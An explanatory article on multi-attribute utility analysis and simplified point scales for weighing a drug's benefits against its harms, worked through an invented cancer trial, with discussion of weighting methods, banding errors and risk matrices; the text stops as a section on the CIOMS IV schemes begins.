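# Point scales for weighing benefits against harms from a single study: a simplified multi-attribute utility analysis

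## How decision analysis adds up benefits and harms, and what a point scale changes

Multi-attribute utility analysis is a way of comparing options that differ in several respects. An analyst scores each option on every attribute (a feature that matters to the choice, such as survival or the rate of a side effect), multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results into one total. The method belongs to decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose when goals conflict or outcomes are uncertain. In health care, the wider family of such methods is called multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA).

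A full analysis takes time because someone has to interview the decision makers, draw a curve for each attribute, set the weights, and test how much the answer changes when the inputs change. A point scale is quicker because it replaces each curve with a few bands, or ranges of results, and every result within a band earns the same fixed number of points. A reader with one published study can then add up its benefits and harms in a few minutes. Either method can be done by hand for a small case.

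### One small trial of an invented drug

Suppose investigators test a new drug in 240 patients with an advanced cancer. They randomly assign 120 to standard care plus the drug and 120 to standard care alone, and follow them until 200 have died. Median survival, the time by which half of a group has died, is 16 months with the drug and 12 months without it. Severe infections occur in 15 patients on the drug (12.5%) and 6 on standard care alone (5%), and lasting nerve damage occurs in 36 (30%) and 12 (10%), respectively. Do four extra months outweigh the added infections and nerve damage?

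Cancer trials measure benefit in a few standard ways. Overall survival is the time from random assignment to death from any cause. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or spreads by a stated measure or the patient dies, whichever comes first. Trials can measure it sooner, since tumours usually grow before the patient dies. In the invented trial, median progression-free survival is 6 months on standard care and 9 months with the drug.

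The hazard ratio is the rate at which an event such as death occurs in the treated group, among those who have not yet had it, divided by the same rate in the control group. A ratio below 1 favours treatment. If both rates stay constant, median survival is inversely proportional to the death rate, so the hazard ratio for death here is 12/16, or 0.75. At any given moment, a patient on the drug has a 25% lower risk of dying than a patient without it. The number of months gained depends on how long patients would live without the drug. With the same ratio of 0.75, patients who would otherwise live 3 months gain 1 month, and patients who would otherwise live 36 months gain 12.

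Ratios mislead about side effects in the same way. In *Applying multiple criteria decision analysis to comparative benefit-risk assessment*, Tervonen, Naci and colleagues (2015) give the example of a treatment that multiplies one risk by 1.5 and another by 0.8. If the starting risks are 2% and 50%, the first rises by one percentage point and the second falls by ten, although the first change looks larger as a ratio. Tervonen and colleagues advise converting every relative effect to an absolute one before weighing benefits against harms. A single trial with a control group allows this directly.

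A study also gives a confidence interval for each result, usually at the 95% level, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with its data. For a hazard ratio, the width of the interval depends mostly on the number of deaths. With two equal groups, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly 2 divided by the square root of that number. With 200 deaths, a hazard ratio of 0.75 has an interval of about 0.57 to 0.99, which corresponds to a gain of between almost zero and about nine months. The increase in infections of 7.5 percentage points has an interval of 0.4 to 14.6 percentage points, and the increase in nerve damage of 20 percentage points has an interval of about 10 to 30. These figures leave out harms that are too rare or too slow to appear in a study of 240 patients.

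### The additive model

The standard way to combine such results is the additive model:

V = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wn·vn

Each v comes from a value function, a curve that converts the measured result on one attribute into a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The weights, w, sum to 1, so V also runs from 0 to 1.

The analyst first fixes a range for each attribute. For the invented drug, the ranges are 10 to 20 months for median survival, 20% down to 0% for severe infections, and 50% down to 0% for nerve damage. The simplest continuous value function is a straight line across the range. Tervonen and colleagues consider straight lines often appropriate for event rates, because a fall from 7% to 5% spares as many patients as a fall from 92% to 90%. Survival may need a curve if a patient would accept more toxicity to go from 6 months to 12 than from 30 months to 36, but a straight line is adequate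 for this example.

Each attribute then gets a swing weight, which is the importance of moving it from the worst to the best end of its stated range. Suppose a patient judges the swing from 10 to 20 months to be twice as important as the swing in infections and six times as important as the swing in nerve damage. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Attribute | Range, worst to best | Weight | Standard care | With the drug |
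|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 10 to 20 months | 0.6 | 12 months, value 0.20 | 16 months, value 0.60 |
| Severe infection | 20% to 0% | 0.3 | 5%, value 0.75 | 12.5%, value 0.375 |
| Nerve damage | 50% to 0% | 0.1 | 10%, value 0.80 | 30%, value 0.40 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.425 | 0.5125 |

The drug scores about 0.09 higher than standard care. Longer survival adds 0.24 to its relative total, while infections subtract 0.11 and nerve damage 0.04. This lead is fragile. It disappears if the drug's true median survival is 14.5 months instead of 16, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.83, well inside the confidence interval. It also disappears for a patient who cares as much about the infection swing as about the survival swing. With weights of 0.45 for survival, 0.45 for infection and 0.1 for nerve damage, standard care scores 0.51 and the drug 0.48.

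### The same trial in bands

A point scale for the same three attributes could divide 20 points in proportion to the first patient's weights, with 12 for survival, 6 for infections and 2 for nerve damage. The scale's cut-points are the boundaries between its bands.

| Attribute | Bands and points | Standard care | With the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median survival | under 11 months: 0; 11 to under 14: 4; 14 to under 18: 8; 18 or more: 12 | 4 | 8 |
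| Severe infection | 16% or more: 0; 10% to under 16%: 2; 4% to under 10%: 4; under 4%: 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Nerve damage | 35% or more: 0; 15% to under 35%: 1; under 15%: 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total of 20 | | 10 | 11 |

The drug still scores higher, with 11 points to 10. As fractions of 20, the totals are 0.55 and 0.50, so the lead has shrunk from 0.09 to 0.05. Four months of extra survival are now worth 0.20 instead of the 0.24 given by the straight line, and the values for infections and nerve damage have each changed by about 0.01. All of these changes come from rounding results to the nearest band, and other cut-points would have rounded them differently.

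A point scale also changes who sets the weights. The weights are the maximum points for each attribute, and the scale's designer chose them. A full analysis would have involved asking patients for their own weights. With the point scale, the second patient, who fears infections as much as an early death, gets the same answer as the first.

### What has to hold before anyone may add

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state that with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that the trade-offs a person accepts among any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the rest. With the weights above, the first patient would accept 15 more points of nerve damage to avoid 2 points of infection, and the model assumes this is true whether median survival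 is 10 months or 20. A patient might refuse that trade when survival is longer, because an infection is over in weeks and lasting nerve damage continues for as long as the patient lives.

Bouyssou and Pirlot give a simpler example in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white with fish, so no fixed number of points for red wine can be right. They add that many writers blame such failures on badly chosen attributes, and choosing different ones often fixes the problem. In *Multiattribute value elicitation*, Morton (2017) describes a house buyer who cares less about a nearby swimming pool if there is also a park nearby. Replacing both attributes with "places to exercise" solves this.

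That repair does not work for length and quality of life. A life extension of zero length has no value however good the health, so Morton concludes that a weighted sum of the two makes no sense. Health economists multiply them instead, which gives the quality-adjusted life year. Morton's objection also applies to cancer scales that add points for survival to points for side effects. It matters most when the options differ greatly in how long patients live, and less when they differ by a few months.

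Analysts nearly always draw each curve separately, which adds a further assumption that the numbers measure strength of preference, so that going from 0 to 0.5 is as big an improvement as going from 0.5 to 1. Dyer and Sarin worked out the theory of such "measurable" value functions in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979). The later paper, by Smith and Dyer, gives an example in which the attributes pass the independence test but adding separately drawn curves still fails. A person values a life at quality × √years × a factor for consumption. These preferences have an additive form, but it adds logarithms. Asked for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, the person would naturally answer 0.6, but the additive model requires 0.45.

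Adding separate scores can reverse a person's preference. With consumption held fixed, the person's own formula gives 1.41 for 2 years in perfect health and 2.12 for 18 years at quality 0.5, so the longer life is better. If quality from 0.2 to 1 and years from 0 to 50 are instead scored on separate curves and added with equal weights, the totals are 0.60 and 0.49, so the shorter life ranks higher. Every point scale also assumes that separate scores can be added, because a step from 4 points to 8 counts exactly as much as a step from 0 to 4.

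Each outcome must also enter the sum only once. When Tervonen and colleagues compared six statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), they counted deaths from any cause, non-fatal strokes and non-fatal heart attacks, because a fatal stroke would otherwise have counted as both a stroke and a death. They also left out the rate at which patients stopped treatment, since most who stopped probably did so because of muscle pain or abnormal liver tests, which were already in the model.

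Correlation between two attributes is not by itself a reason to drop one. A blood thinner prevents clots and causes bleeding through the same action, but clots and bleeds both belong in the analysis because they are separate events that happen to patients.

In cancer, the usual source of double counting is the overlap between progression-free and overall survival. Suppose the analyst adds progression-free survival to the invented example, with a range of 4 to 14 months and half the weight of overall survival. The drug's lead rises from 0.09 to 0.14, although some of the added evidence is deaths already counted in overall survival. Time without a growing tumour may still be valuable in itself. Edwards (1976), in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, gives a workable rule: if two overlapping attributes must both stay, the analyst should check that their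 combined weight matches their combined importance.

A weight applies only to the range of outcomes it was set for. If deaths range from 2% to 6% and withdrawals from treatment from 10% to 50%, weights of 100 and 1 mean that the rise in deaths from 2% to 6% is a hundred times worse than the rise in withdrawals from 10% to 50%. According to Tervonen and colleagues, the weights have no other meaning, and asking whether death matters more than muscle pain is meaningless in this model. If an analyst widens the infection range in the invented example from 0–20% to 0–40% but leaves its weight at 0.3, the drug's penalty for infections falls by half, from 0.11 to 0.06, even though the same patients get the same infections. The analyst therefore has to ask the weighting question again whenever the range is widened.

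### Value and utility

So far each option has had one known result per attribute, so a value function is enough to rank the options. Abbas (2010) explains in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* that when outcomes are uncertain, the decision-maker needs a utility function, which also reflects attitude to risk, and should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

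Utility is measured by asking people about gambles. If a patient finds 13 months for certain as attractive as a coin toss between 10 months and 20, then 13 months has a utility of 0.5, because it is worth as much to the patient as a 50% chance of the best outcome. On the straight-line value function above, 13 months has a value of 0.3. The difference reflects the patient's dislike of risk. An experiment on a non-financial choice, *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* (2015), compared value and utility functions in the same people and found that they were not equivalent. An S-shaped curve gave the best conversion from value to utility.

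Adding up utilities takes a stricter test as well. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, sets out conditions under which the combined utility must take one of two forms. Besides independent trade-offs, he requires that a person's preferences among gambles on an attribute stay the same wherever the other attributes are fixed. Each attribute then has a scaling constant, the utility of having that attribute at its best and all the others at their worst. If the constants sum to 1, utilities add. If they do not, the form is multiplicative:

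1 + k·U = (1 + k·k1·u1) × (1 + k·k2·u2) × ... × (1 + k·kn·un)

Here the numbered k's are the scaling constants, and they determine the plain k. A person might value escaping infection alone at 0.7 and escaping nerve damage alone at 0.6, on a scale where escaping both is worth 1. Adding the two values would give 1.3. The multiplicative form corrects this with a negative k, so that the second escape adds less than it would have added alone.

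Point scales are value scales in this sense, even if their names suggest otherwise. They treat a group result, such as a median of 16 months, as the consequence of choosing the drug, although no patient can count on 16 months. Edwards defended the same simplification on practical grounds, arguing that it is often enough to treat an action as if its outcome were certain. For harms, this makes little difference, because a patient's expected loss from an infection is proportional to its probability. For survival, it ignores the spread between patients who die early and those who live for years, which might matter a good deal to a cautious patient.

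### From Keeney and Raiffa to SMART

The mathematics of additive measurement came out of economics and psychology in the early 1960s. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the standard text, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, in 1976. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2010) dates MCDA from that book and counts MCDA among only three quantitative approaches comprehensive enough to express a drug's overall balance of benefit and risk as a number. Keeney and Raiffa also gave tests for a good set of attributes, which Morton lists. The set should distinguish between the options, include everything the decision-makers care about, stay small, contain no duplicates, and meet the independence condition.

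Some early applications were medical. For his doctorate, Keeney worked out a utility function for the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance running short against letting blood expire. He acknowledged that putting numbers on preferences was the weakest part of the method.

The psychologist Ward Edwards thought the questions were to blame. In his experience, people's choices between imaginary gambles and trade-offs were unreliable, and the questions bored them into rejecting the process or giving whatever answer seemed to be expected. He had proposed a simpler procedure in 1971, and in the 1976 paper he set it out in ten steps and named it the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique (SMART).

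In SMART, the analyst makes a short list of attributes (eight is plenty, fifteen too many) and ranks them by importance. The least important gets a rating of 10, the others are rated in proportion, and each rating is divided by the sum to give a weight. The analyst then scores each option on each attribute by its position on a straight line between the lowest and highest plausible results, and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. For the invented drug, the ratings would be 10 for nerve damage, 30 for infections and 60 for survival, and the totals would be the 0.5125 and 0.425 already worked out. A point scale goes further than SMART by replacing the straight line with steps and, usually, by fixing the ratings in advance for everybody.

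Edwards had evidence that using straight lines in place of the true curves does little harm. When more of an attribute is always better, or always worse, totals from straight lines typically correlated above 0.99 with totals from the true curves. Survival and side-effect rates meet that condition. But a high correlation across many options does not guarantee the right answer on two that lie close together. Edwards himself noted that once the plainly inferior options are removed, those left tend to be good on one attribute and bad on another. The stronger that negative correlation, the less an additive total can be trusted when preferences on the attributes interact. In 1976 he knew of no detailed study of how much this mattered. Cancer drugs often show this pattern, since doctors have little reason to keep using a drug that is both less effective and more toxic than its rival.

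## Choosing the bands and the points

The 20-point scale for the invented cancer drug appeared with its bands already set. Its designer had to decide how wide a range each attribute covers, where to divide that range into bands, how many points each band earns, and how much each attribute counts relative to the others.

### Fixing the range

In a full analysis of a few known drugs, the analyst can set the range from the drugs' own results, scoring the worst 0 and the best 1. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, calls this a local scale. On a global scale, the decision-maker decides which results should score 0 and which should get full marks, whether or not any option reaches them. A point scale has to be global because it must work for studies that nobody has run yet.

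Monat shows how badly a local scale can mislead. A buyer choosing among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100 gives price 70% of the weight and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. Stretching the $200 difference over a scale from 0 to 10 makes the cheapest car win with 7.0 points, while the most expensive car, which is the best of the three on everything else, gets 3.0. Reducing the weight of price to 18%, in proportion to its small range, makes the most expensive car win by 8.2 to 1.8.

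A global range has a drawback too, because the scale doesn't distinguish between results beyond the same end of the range. On the invented scale, every median of 18 months or more earns the full 12 points, so a drug with a median of 40 months scores the same as one with a median of 18. Widening the range solves this but requires wider bands or more of them.

### Placing the cut-points

The easiest choice is to make the bands equally wide. With a range of 10 to 20 months and five bands, the cut-points fall at 12, 14, 16 and 18 months. Equal bands work when the value function is close to a straight line. If patients care more about the early months than the later ones, the lower bands cover more value than the upper ones, so the scale is least precise for the months patients care about most.

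Bisection, or midvalue splitting, gives bands of equal value. The analyst asks which median survival splits the range into two equally good improvements. A patient might answer 14 months, meaning that going from 10 to 14 is as good as going from 14 to 20. The same question about each half might give 11.5 and 16.5. The three answers divide the range into four bands, each covering a quarter of the value. For five bands, the analyst draws a curve through the answers and reads off the survival times with values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

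The answers depend partly on the starting point the analyst offers. Sun et al. (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested this on 320 people. The starting point could change the curves, and therefore the options' totals. The effect was smaller when the analyst countered with an opposite starting point or offered none.

A designer can place the cut-points between bands at thresholds of clinical importance, where the meaning of a result changes. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes severity bands of this kind from the UK's National Health Service. An injury that lengthens a hospital stay by 1 to 3 days is low severity, 4 to 15 days is medium, more than 15 days is high, and death is in the top band. Clinicians can understand and dispute such cut-points without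 knowing any decision analysis. The bands rarely cover equal amounts of value, though, so the designer has to set the points for each one separately. Thresholds can also be calculated, as the German ones for added benefit are.

Often a panel of experts agrees on the cut-points, and their quality then depends on how precisely the panel words them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from the car industry's safety standard. One band covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where a situation that arises six times a year belongs. This matters because moving a borderline case down one safety class can halve development costs, according to Krisper.

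Readers often cannot find out what a panel did. *The Use of Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Decision Making in Healthcare* (Gongora-Salazar, Rocks and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 219 applications of MCDA. Group discussion settled the criteria in 80 of them, and another 86 did not report how the criteria were agreed. Cut-points are a finer detail than criteria, so there is little reason to expect better reporting of them.

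### Giving each band its points

If the designer already has a value function, the natural score for a band is the value at its middle. Five bands that cover equal ranges of value then score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Most published scales instead start at 0 and end at the maximum. This stretches all totals alike, and so leaves the ranking unchanged, if every attribute has the same number of equal bands. It can change the ranking if, for example, one attribute has three bands and another has six.

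Without a curve, the designer can ask experts to value the bands directly. *A framework for the recursive risk-ranking of foodborne zoonotic threats* describes this approach for infections that pass from animals to people through food. Each expert ranked ten levels of harm, from no impact to the worst, then scored the differences between them on a scale from 0 for no impact to 100 for the worst level. The analysts kept each expert's scores separate, which preserved disagreement that a consensus meeting would have hidden.

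Experts who find it hard to produce numbers like these can use MACBETH, a method that Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick developed in the 1990s. For each pair of bands, the expert says in words whether the difference in attractiveness is very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. Software then looks for scores in which every stronger difference is larger than every weaker one. Suppose an expert calls the three steps between four infection bands weak, moderate and strong, going from the best band to the worst. Scores of 100, 78, 44 and 0 would fit, but so would many others, so the expert has to review the software's proposal and adjust it.

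A third source is the choice survey, or discrete choice experiment. Respondents see pairs of imaginary treatments and pick one from each. A statistical model then finds the number for each level of each attribute that best predicts the choices. In *A discrete choice experiment to explore patients' willingness to risk disease relapse*, a survey about psoriatic arthritis, cutting the risk of relapse from 50% to 30% was worth 0.49 and cutting it from 30% to 10% was worth 0.47, so it would be fair to give those two steps equal points. Going from severe nausea to some nausea was worth 1.87, and going from some to none was worth 0.80. If each step in relapse risk earns one point, the first step in nausea should earn almost four and the second a little under two.

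Designers who skip this process and number the bands by hand make the same judgments without evidence. Krisper lists several common numberings for five bands, including 1 to 5 and the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If one option is in the top band on one attribute and the bottom band on another, and a second option is in the second-highest band on both, the second wins by 8 to 6 with the first numbering but loses by 17 to 16 with the doubling series.

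### Weighting one attribute against another

To find swing weights, the analyst describes an imaginary option with the worst result on every attribute and asks which attribute the patient would most like to improve to its best result. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the patient rates the others against it. The first patient in the invented example would give 100 to survival, 50 to infections and about 17 to nerve damage. Dividing each by their sum, 167, gives the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

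The trade-off procedure instead uses two options that the patient likes equally. If 14 months of survival with a 10% infection rate is as good as 16 months with 18%, the extra 2 months (a fifth of the survival range) offset the extra 8 percentage points of infection (two fifths of the infection range), so survival has twice the weight. Such ratios apply to whole ranges. *A simulated maximum likelihood procedure for analyzing imprecise trade‐off thresholds* uses preference data from 560 patients with myeloma (a blood cancer), with one-year progression-free survival running from 50% to 90% and the risk of severe toxicity from 20% to 80%. If progression-free survival had twice the weight of severe toxicity, and value changed in a straight line across each range, one percentage point of progression-free survival would be worth three points of severe toxicity.

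The starting point of these procedures also biases the answers. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people to weight three features of an apartment. The weights depended on whether the questions compared everything with the most important feature or with the least important one. Using both as references reduced the bias. Sun and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on SMART, which starts from the least important attribute, and on swing weighting, which starts from the most important. Both methods gave too little weight to important attributes and too much to unimportant ones.

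Choice surveys can give very different weights from swing weighting. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* used both methods on lung cancer patients in Belgium and Italy. Five-year survival got 59% to 63% of the total weight in the choice survey and 31% to 33% in swing weighting. A similar drop in survival's weight, from 0.6 to 0.32, would turn the invented drug's lead of 0.09 into a deficit of 0.13 if the two harms shared the rest in the same proportion as before.

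*Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, which covers devices for monitoring blood sugar, found that swing weights hardly differed. Among 459 respondents, the average weights of seven attributes ranged only from 0.12 to 0.17, where an even split would be 0.14. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the explanation that people begin with an even split and then adjust too little. If so, the swing weights in both studies are too flat. But the weights from the choice survey may be too uneven, since a tired respondent can get through a long series of choices by looking only at survival. Nobody has a true set of weights to check either method against, so a designer would do well to recompute the totals with both sets of weights.

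### People who ignore the range

People tend to forget the stated range when they give weights. Researchers measure the problem with a range sensitivity index. They ask for weights over one range, change the range, ask again, and compare the change with the one that the additive model requires. In terms of the odds of a weight, w/(1 − w), the index is:

(observed odds − original odds) / (required odds − original odds)

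An index of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. If the analyst halves the survival range in the invented example, from 10–20 months to 12–17 months, the weight of survival should fall from 0.60 to 0.43.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for weights. According to Monat, who reviewed these experiments, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. In the example, direct ratings would leave survival at 0.59, and swing weighting would lower it only to 0.51. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found too little adjustment, with an average index of 0.34 according to Monat. Five of six earlier experiments by Beattie and Baron showed no adjustment.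 People did respond to the range in the sixth, which used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that they could not relate to anything they knew.

That exception suggests that people judge against ranges of their own. Monat found the same when 42 people rated two restaurants, since 88% said they had compared them with others they knew. He proposes asking each person for a personal global range and then accepting plain importance weights, without mentioning swings. This spares people a confusing question, but it works only if the range they name is the one they had in mind when they gave the weight, which Monat concedes still needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber found weights based on an intuitive range no better than the others. Contrary to Monat's worry, swing weights on a global scale would not correct for the range twice, because a wider range needs a larger weight just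 to keep the value of each month the same.

With a point scale, it is easy to weight the criteria before setting their ranges, and the error is hard to see. A committee agrees that survival matters twice as much as toxicity and allots them 12 points and 6. Someone then draws the bands, which determine how many months of survival the 12 points represent. The analytic hierarchy process, the most common weighting method in health care according to Gongora-Salazar and colleagues, allows the same error. Its standard question is how many times more important one criterion is than another, and the analyst can ask it without stating any range.

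### Weights from a ranking alone

Ranking is easier than rating. If a patient says only that survival matters most, then infections, then nerve damage, many sets of weights fit. The rank-order centroid takes the one at the centre of them. With n attributes, the weight of the attribute in position i is:

w(i) = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + ... + 1/n)

For three attributes, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The formula averages the extreme cases that the ranking allows, which are all the weight on the first attribute, an even split between the first two, and an even split among all three.

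The centroid weights happen to be close to the first patient's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Another patient with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 has the same ranking but prefers standard care, by 0.07. The centroid weights would favor the drug for both patients.

Sarabando and Dias, in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, extended the idea from weights to values. If people only rank the results on an attribute, the centroid spaces their values equally. By this method, a designer who knows only the order of four bands would give them 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. People can usually say a little more, such as which step between neighbouring results is the largest. With four levels, ranking the three steps gives them sizes of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, the same three numbers as before. If the lowest step is the largest and the middle one the smallest, the levels have values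 of 0, 0.61, 0.72 and 1.

Sarabando and Dias tested these shortcuts by simulation. They generated 5,000 random problems for each combination of 5, 10 or 15 attributes and 5, 10 or 15 options, found the best option using the exact numbers, and counted how often each shortcut led to the same choice.

| What the analyst knows | Shortcut picks the true best option |
|---|---|
| Exact values, ranked weights | 80–88% |
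| Exact weights, ranked values | 77–81% |
| Exact weights, ranked values and ranked steps | 91–93% |
| Ranked weights, ranked values and ranked steps | 79–84% |
| Ranked weights, ranked values | 71–76% |

Ranking the steps as well as the values takes a few more questions and removes more than half of the mistakes when the weights are exact. When the analyst had only ranks for weights and values, the chosen option fell short of the best one by an average of 0.04 to 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, and by 0.19 to 0.54 in the worst single cases.

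These rates probably overstate how well the shortcuts work for drugs, because many of the random options are plainly poor. Drugs that doctors seriously compare usually show the pattern Edwards noted among shortlisted options, and a small error in the weights can then decide the result.

### How far banding can go wrong

Suppose that a band covers an amount d of value and every result in it gets the score at its midpoint. No result is then further than d/2 from its score. In a weighted total, the error for one option is at most half the sum of w·d over all the attributes. One option's total may be too high and the other's too low, so the gap between two options can be wrong by up to:

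w1·d1 + w2·d2 + ... + wn·dn

With five equal bands on every attribute, each d is 0.2, and since the weights sum to 1, the bound is also 0.2. If the banded scores of two options differ by more than 0.2, or more than 4 points on a 20-point scale with midpoint scoring, their order is certain to be right. Ten equal bands would halve the bound to 0.1.

Smaller differences can come out backwards. Take two equally weighted attributes with five equal bands each.

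| | True value, attribute 1 | True value, attribute 2 | True total | Midpoint scores | Banded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Option B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |

A is better by 0.08, but the scale puts B ahead by 0.10, an error of 0.18, which is close to the largest possible. If the first attribute is survival, ranging from 10 to 20 months, and the second is infections, ranging from 20% to 0%, median survival is 14.1 months with B and 13.9 with A. The six extra days put B one band higher. The infection rate is 8.2% with A and 11.8% with B, but A gets no extra points for this much larger difference because both rates lie in the same band.

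Banding can reverse a ranking only when each option is better than the other on at least one attribute, which is also when people want a scale. If one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, banding can turn its lead into a tie but not into a loss.

Typical errors are smaller than this worst-case bound. If results fall at random within their bands, the standard deviation of the error in the gap is about 0.06 for two equally weighted attributes with five equal bands. With five such attributes it is about 0.04, because errors in different directions partly cancel. The worst case remains 0.2 for any number of attributes.

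Unequal bands can be worse than these figures suggest. On the invented 20-point scale, raising the median from 13.9 to 14 months gains a drug the same 4 points as raising it from 11 to 17.9 months.

### Results that fall on a cut-point

All of this assumes that the study measured the true effect, but studies measure with error. Suppose a drug's true hazard ratio is exactly 0.80 and the scale has a cut-point there. In repeated trials, the estimates scatter roughly evenly on both sides, so about half of the trials fall in the better band and half in the worse one. Two trials of this drug would therefore fall in different bands about half the time. Larger trials bring the estimates closer to 0.80, but about half still fall on each side.

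When the true ratio is not at the cut-point, a larger trial's estimate is more likely to fall on the correct side. If the true ratio is 0.75 and the cut-point is 0.80, the estimate falls on the wrong side about 32% of the time in a trial with 200 deaths and about 18% of the time in one with 800.

Even if the invented drug's true effect were exactly what the trial found, its total could change from one trial to the next. If investigators repeated the trial many times with the same number of deaths and the same results for harms, about 17% of the trials would show a median under 14 months, giving the drug 7 points against 10 for standard care. About 20% would show a median of 18 months or more, giving the drug 15 points. The rest would give the 11 points already worked out. Averaging the points over the plausible range of the effect can soften these jumps, because a median just above a cut-point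 then earns almost the same as one just below it, but the reader needs a calculator.

### The same problem in risk matrices

These errors also occur in risk matrices, which many organisations use to decide which hazards to deal with first. A risk matrix is a table with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share, sometimes under 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the ratings can be worse than chance.

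Vatanpour and colleagues explain how a matrix can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with one cut-point at 0.5, and risk is their product. The matrix rates a hazard low if it is in the low band on both, and medium if it is in the high band on only one. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, a hazard with 0.375 on each has a risk of 0.14 and is rated low, while a hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 has a risk of 0.09 and is rated medium. Under this constraint, every hazard that the matrix rates low has a higher risk than every hazard that it rates medium.

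Krisper lists 24 problems with such scales and recommends abandoning them. He repeats an example from Cox in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, losing 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably fall in the highest frequency band, but the ten-pound spill gets a higher severity. The second machine therefore gets the worse rating, though it loses only a fifth as much fuel.

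Some critics object to adding or multiplying band numbers, because the numbers often record only an order and the result then has no clear meaning. The objection is strongest against multiplication. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on checks of radiotherapy plans, raises it against its own method, which multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. Ratings of 1 and 5 have a product of 5, which is higher than the product of 4 for ratings of 2 and 2. If the same bands are numbered from 0 instead of 1, the products become 0 and 1, and the order reverses. This renumbering doesn't affect the order of sums, since every total falls by the same amount, but changing the spacing between bands can, as the doubling series showed. Krisper rejects adding ranks too, and is right if a scale's points are only labels,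 but adding them is legitimate if the designer measured the differences in value between bands.

Several later papers defend the matrix or try to repair it. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) proposed logarithmic axes, on which each band's limits are a fixed multiple of the previous band's, to separate hazards of very different sizes. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition Cox warned about. One rating covered a thousandfold range of risks, from 0.003 to 3, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order. This is weak reassurance, because the severity figures used to calculate the risks came from the same bands as the matrix. When the researchers added four hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data, the matrix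 produced a reversal. They concluded that users should keep the matrix to inform decisions but not let it determine them.

A side-effect scale that bands the probability of each grade of severity separately can miss a large combined risk. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes this fault in weather warnings that band the probabilities of moderate, severe and extreme rainfall, with the lowest cut-point at 10%. A 9% chance of each triggers no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%, while an 11% chance of moderate rain and nothing worse does trigger one. The paper's solution is to nest the categories, so that forecasters give probabilities for "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse". Nesting the grades of a side-effect scale in the same way fixes the fault there too.

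Readers can also misjudge the steps on a banded scale. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people, using matrices in which each likelihood band was about five times the one below. People compared risks better when the labels grew at the same rate (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5. The equivalent on a point scale with unequal bands would be to print the points beside each band, so readers don't have to assume the steps are equal.

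## General-purpose scales for any drug: the principle of threes, TURBO and Eli Lilly's model

Three published schemes are meant to work for any medicine. Two appear in *Benefit-Risk Balance for Marketed Drugs* (1998), a report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). CIOMS is a Geneva body whose working groups bring drug regulators and companies together to agree on safety practice. Its fourth working group wrote the report, so people usually call it CIOMS IV.

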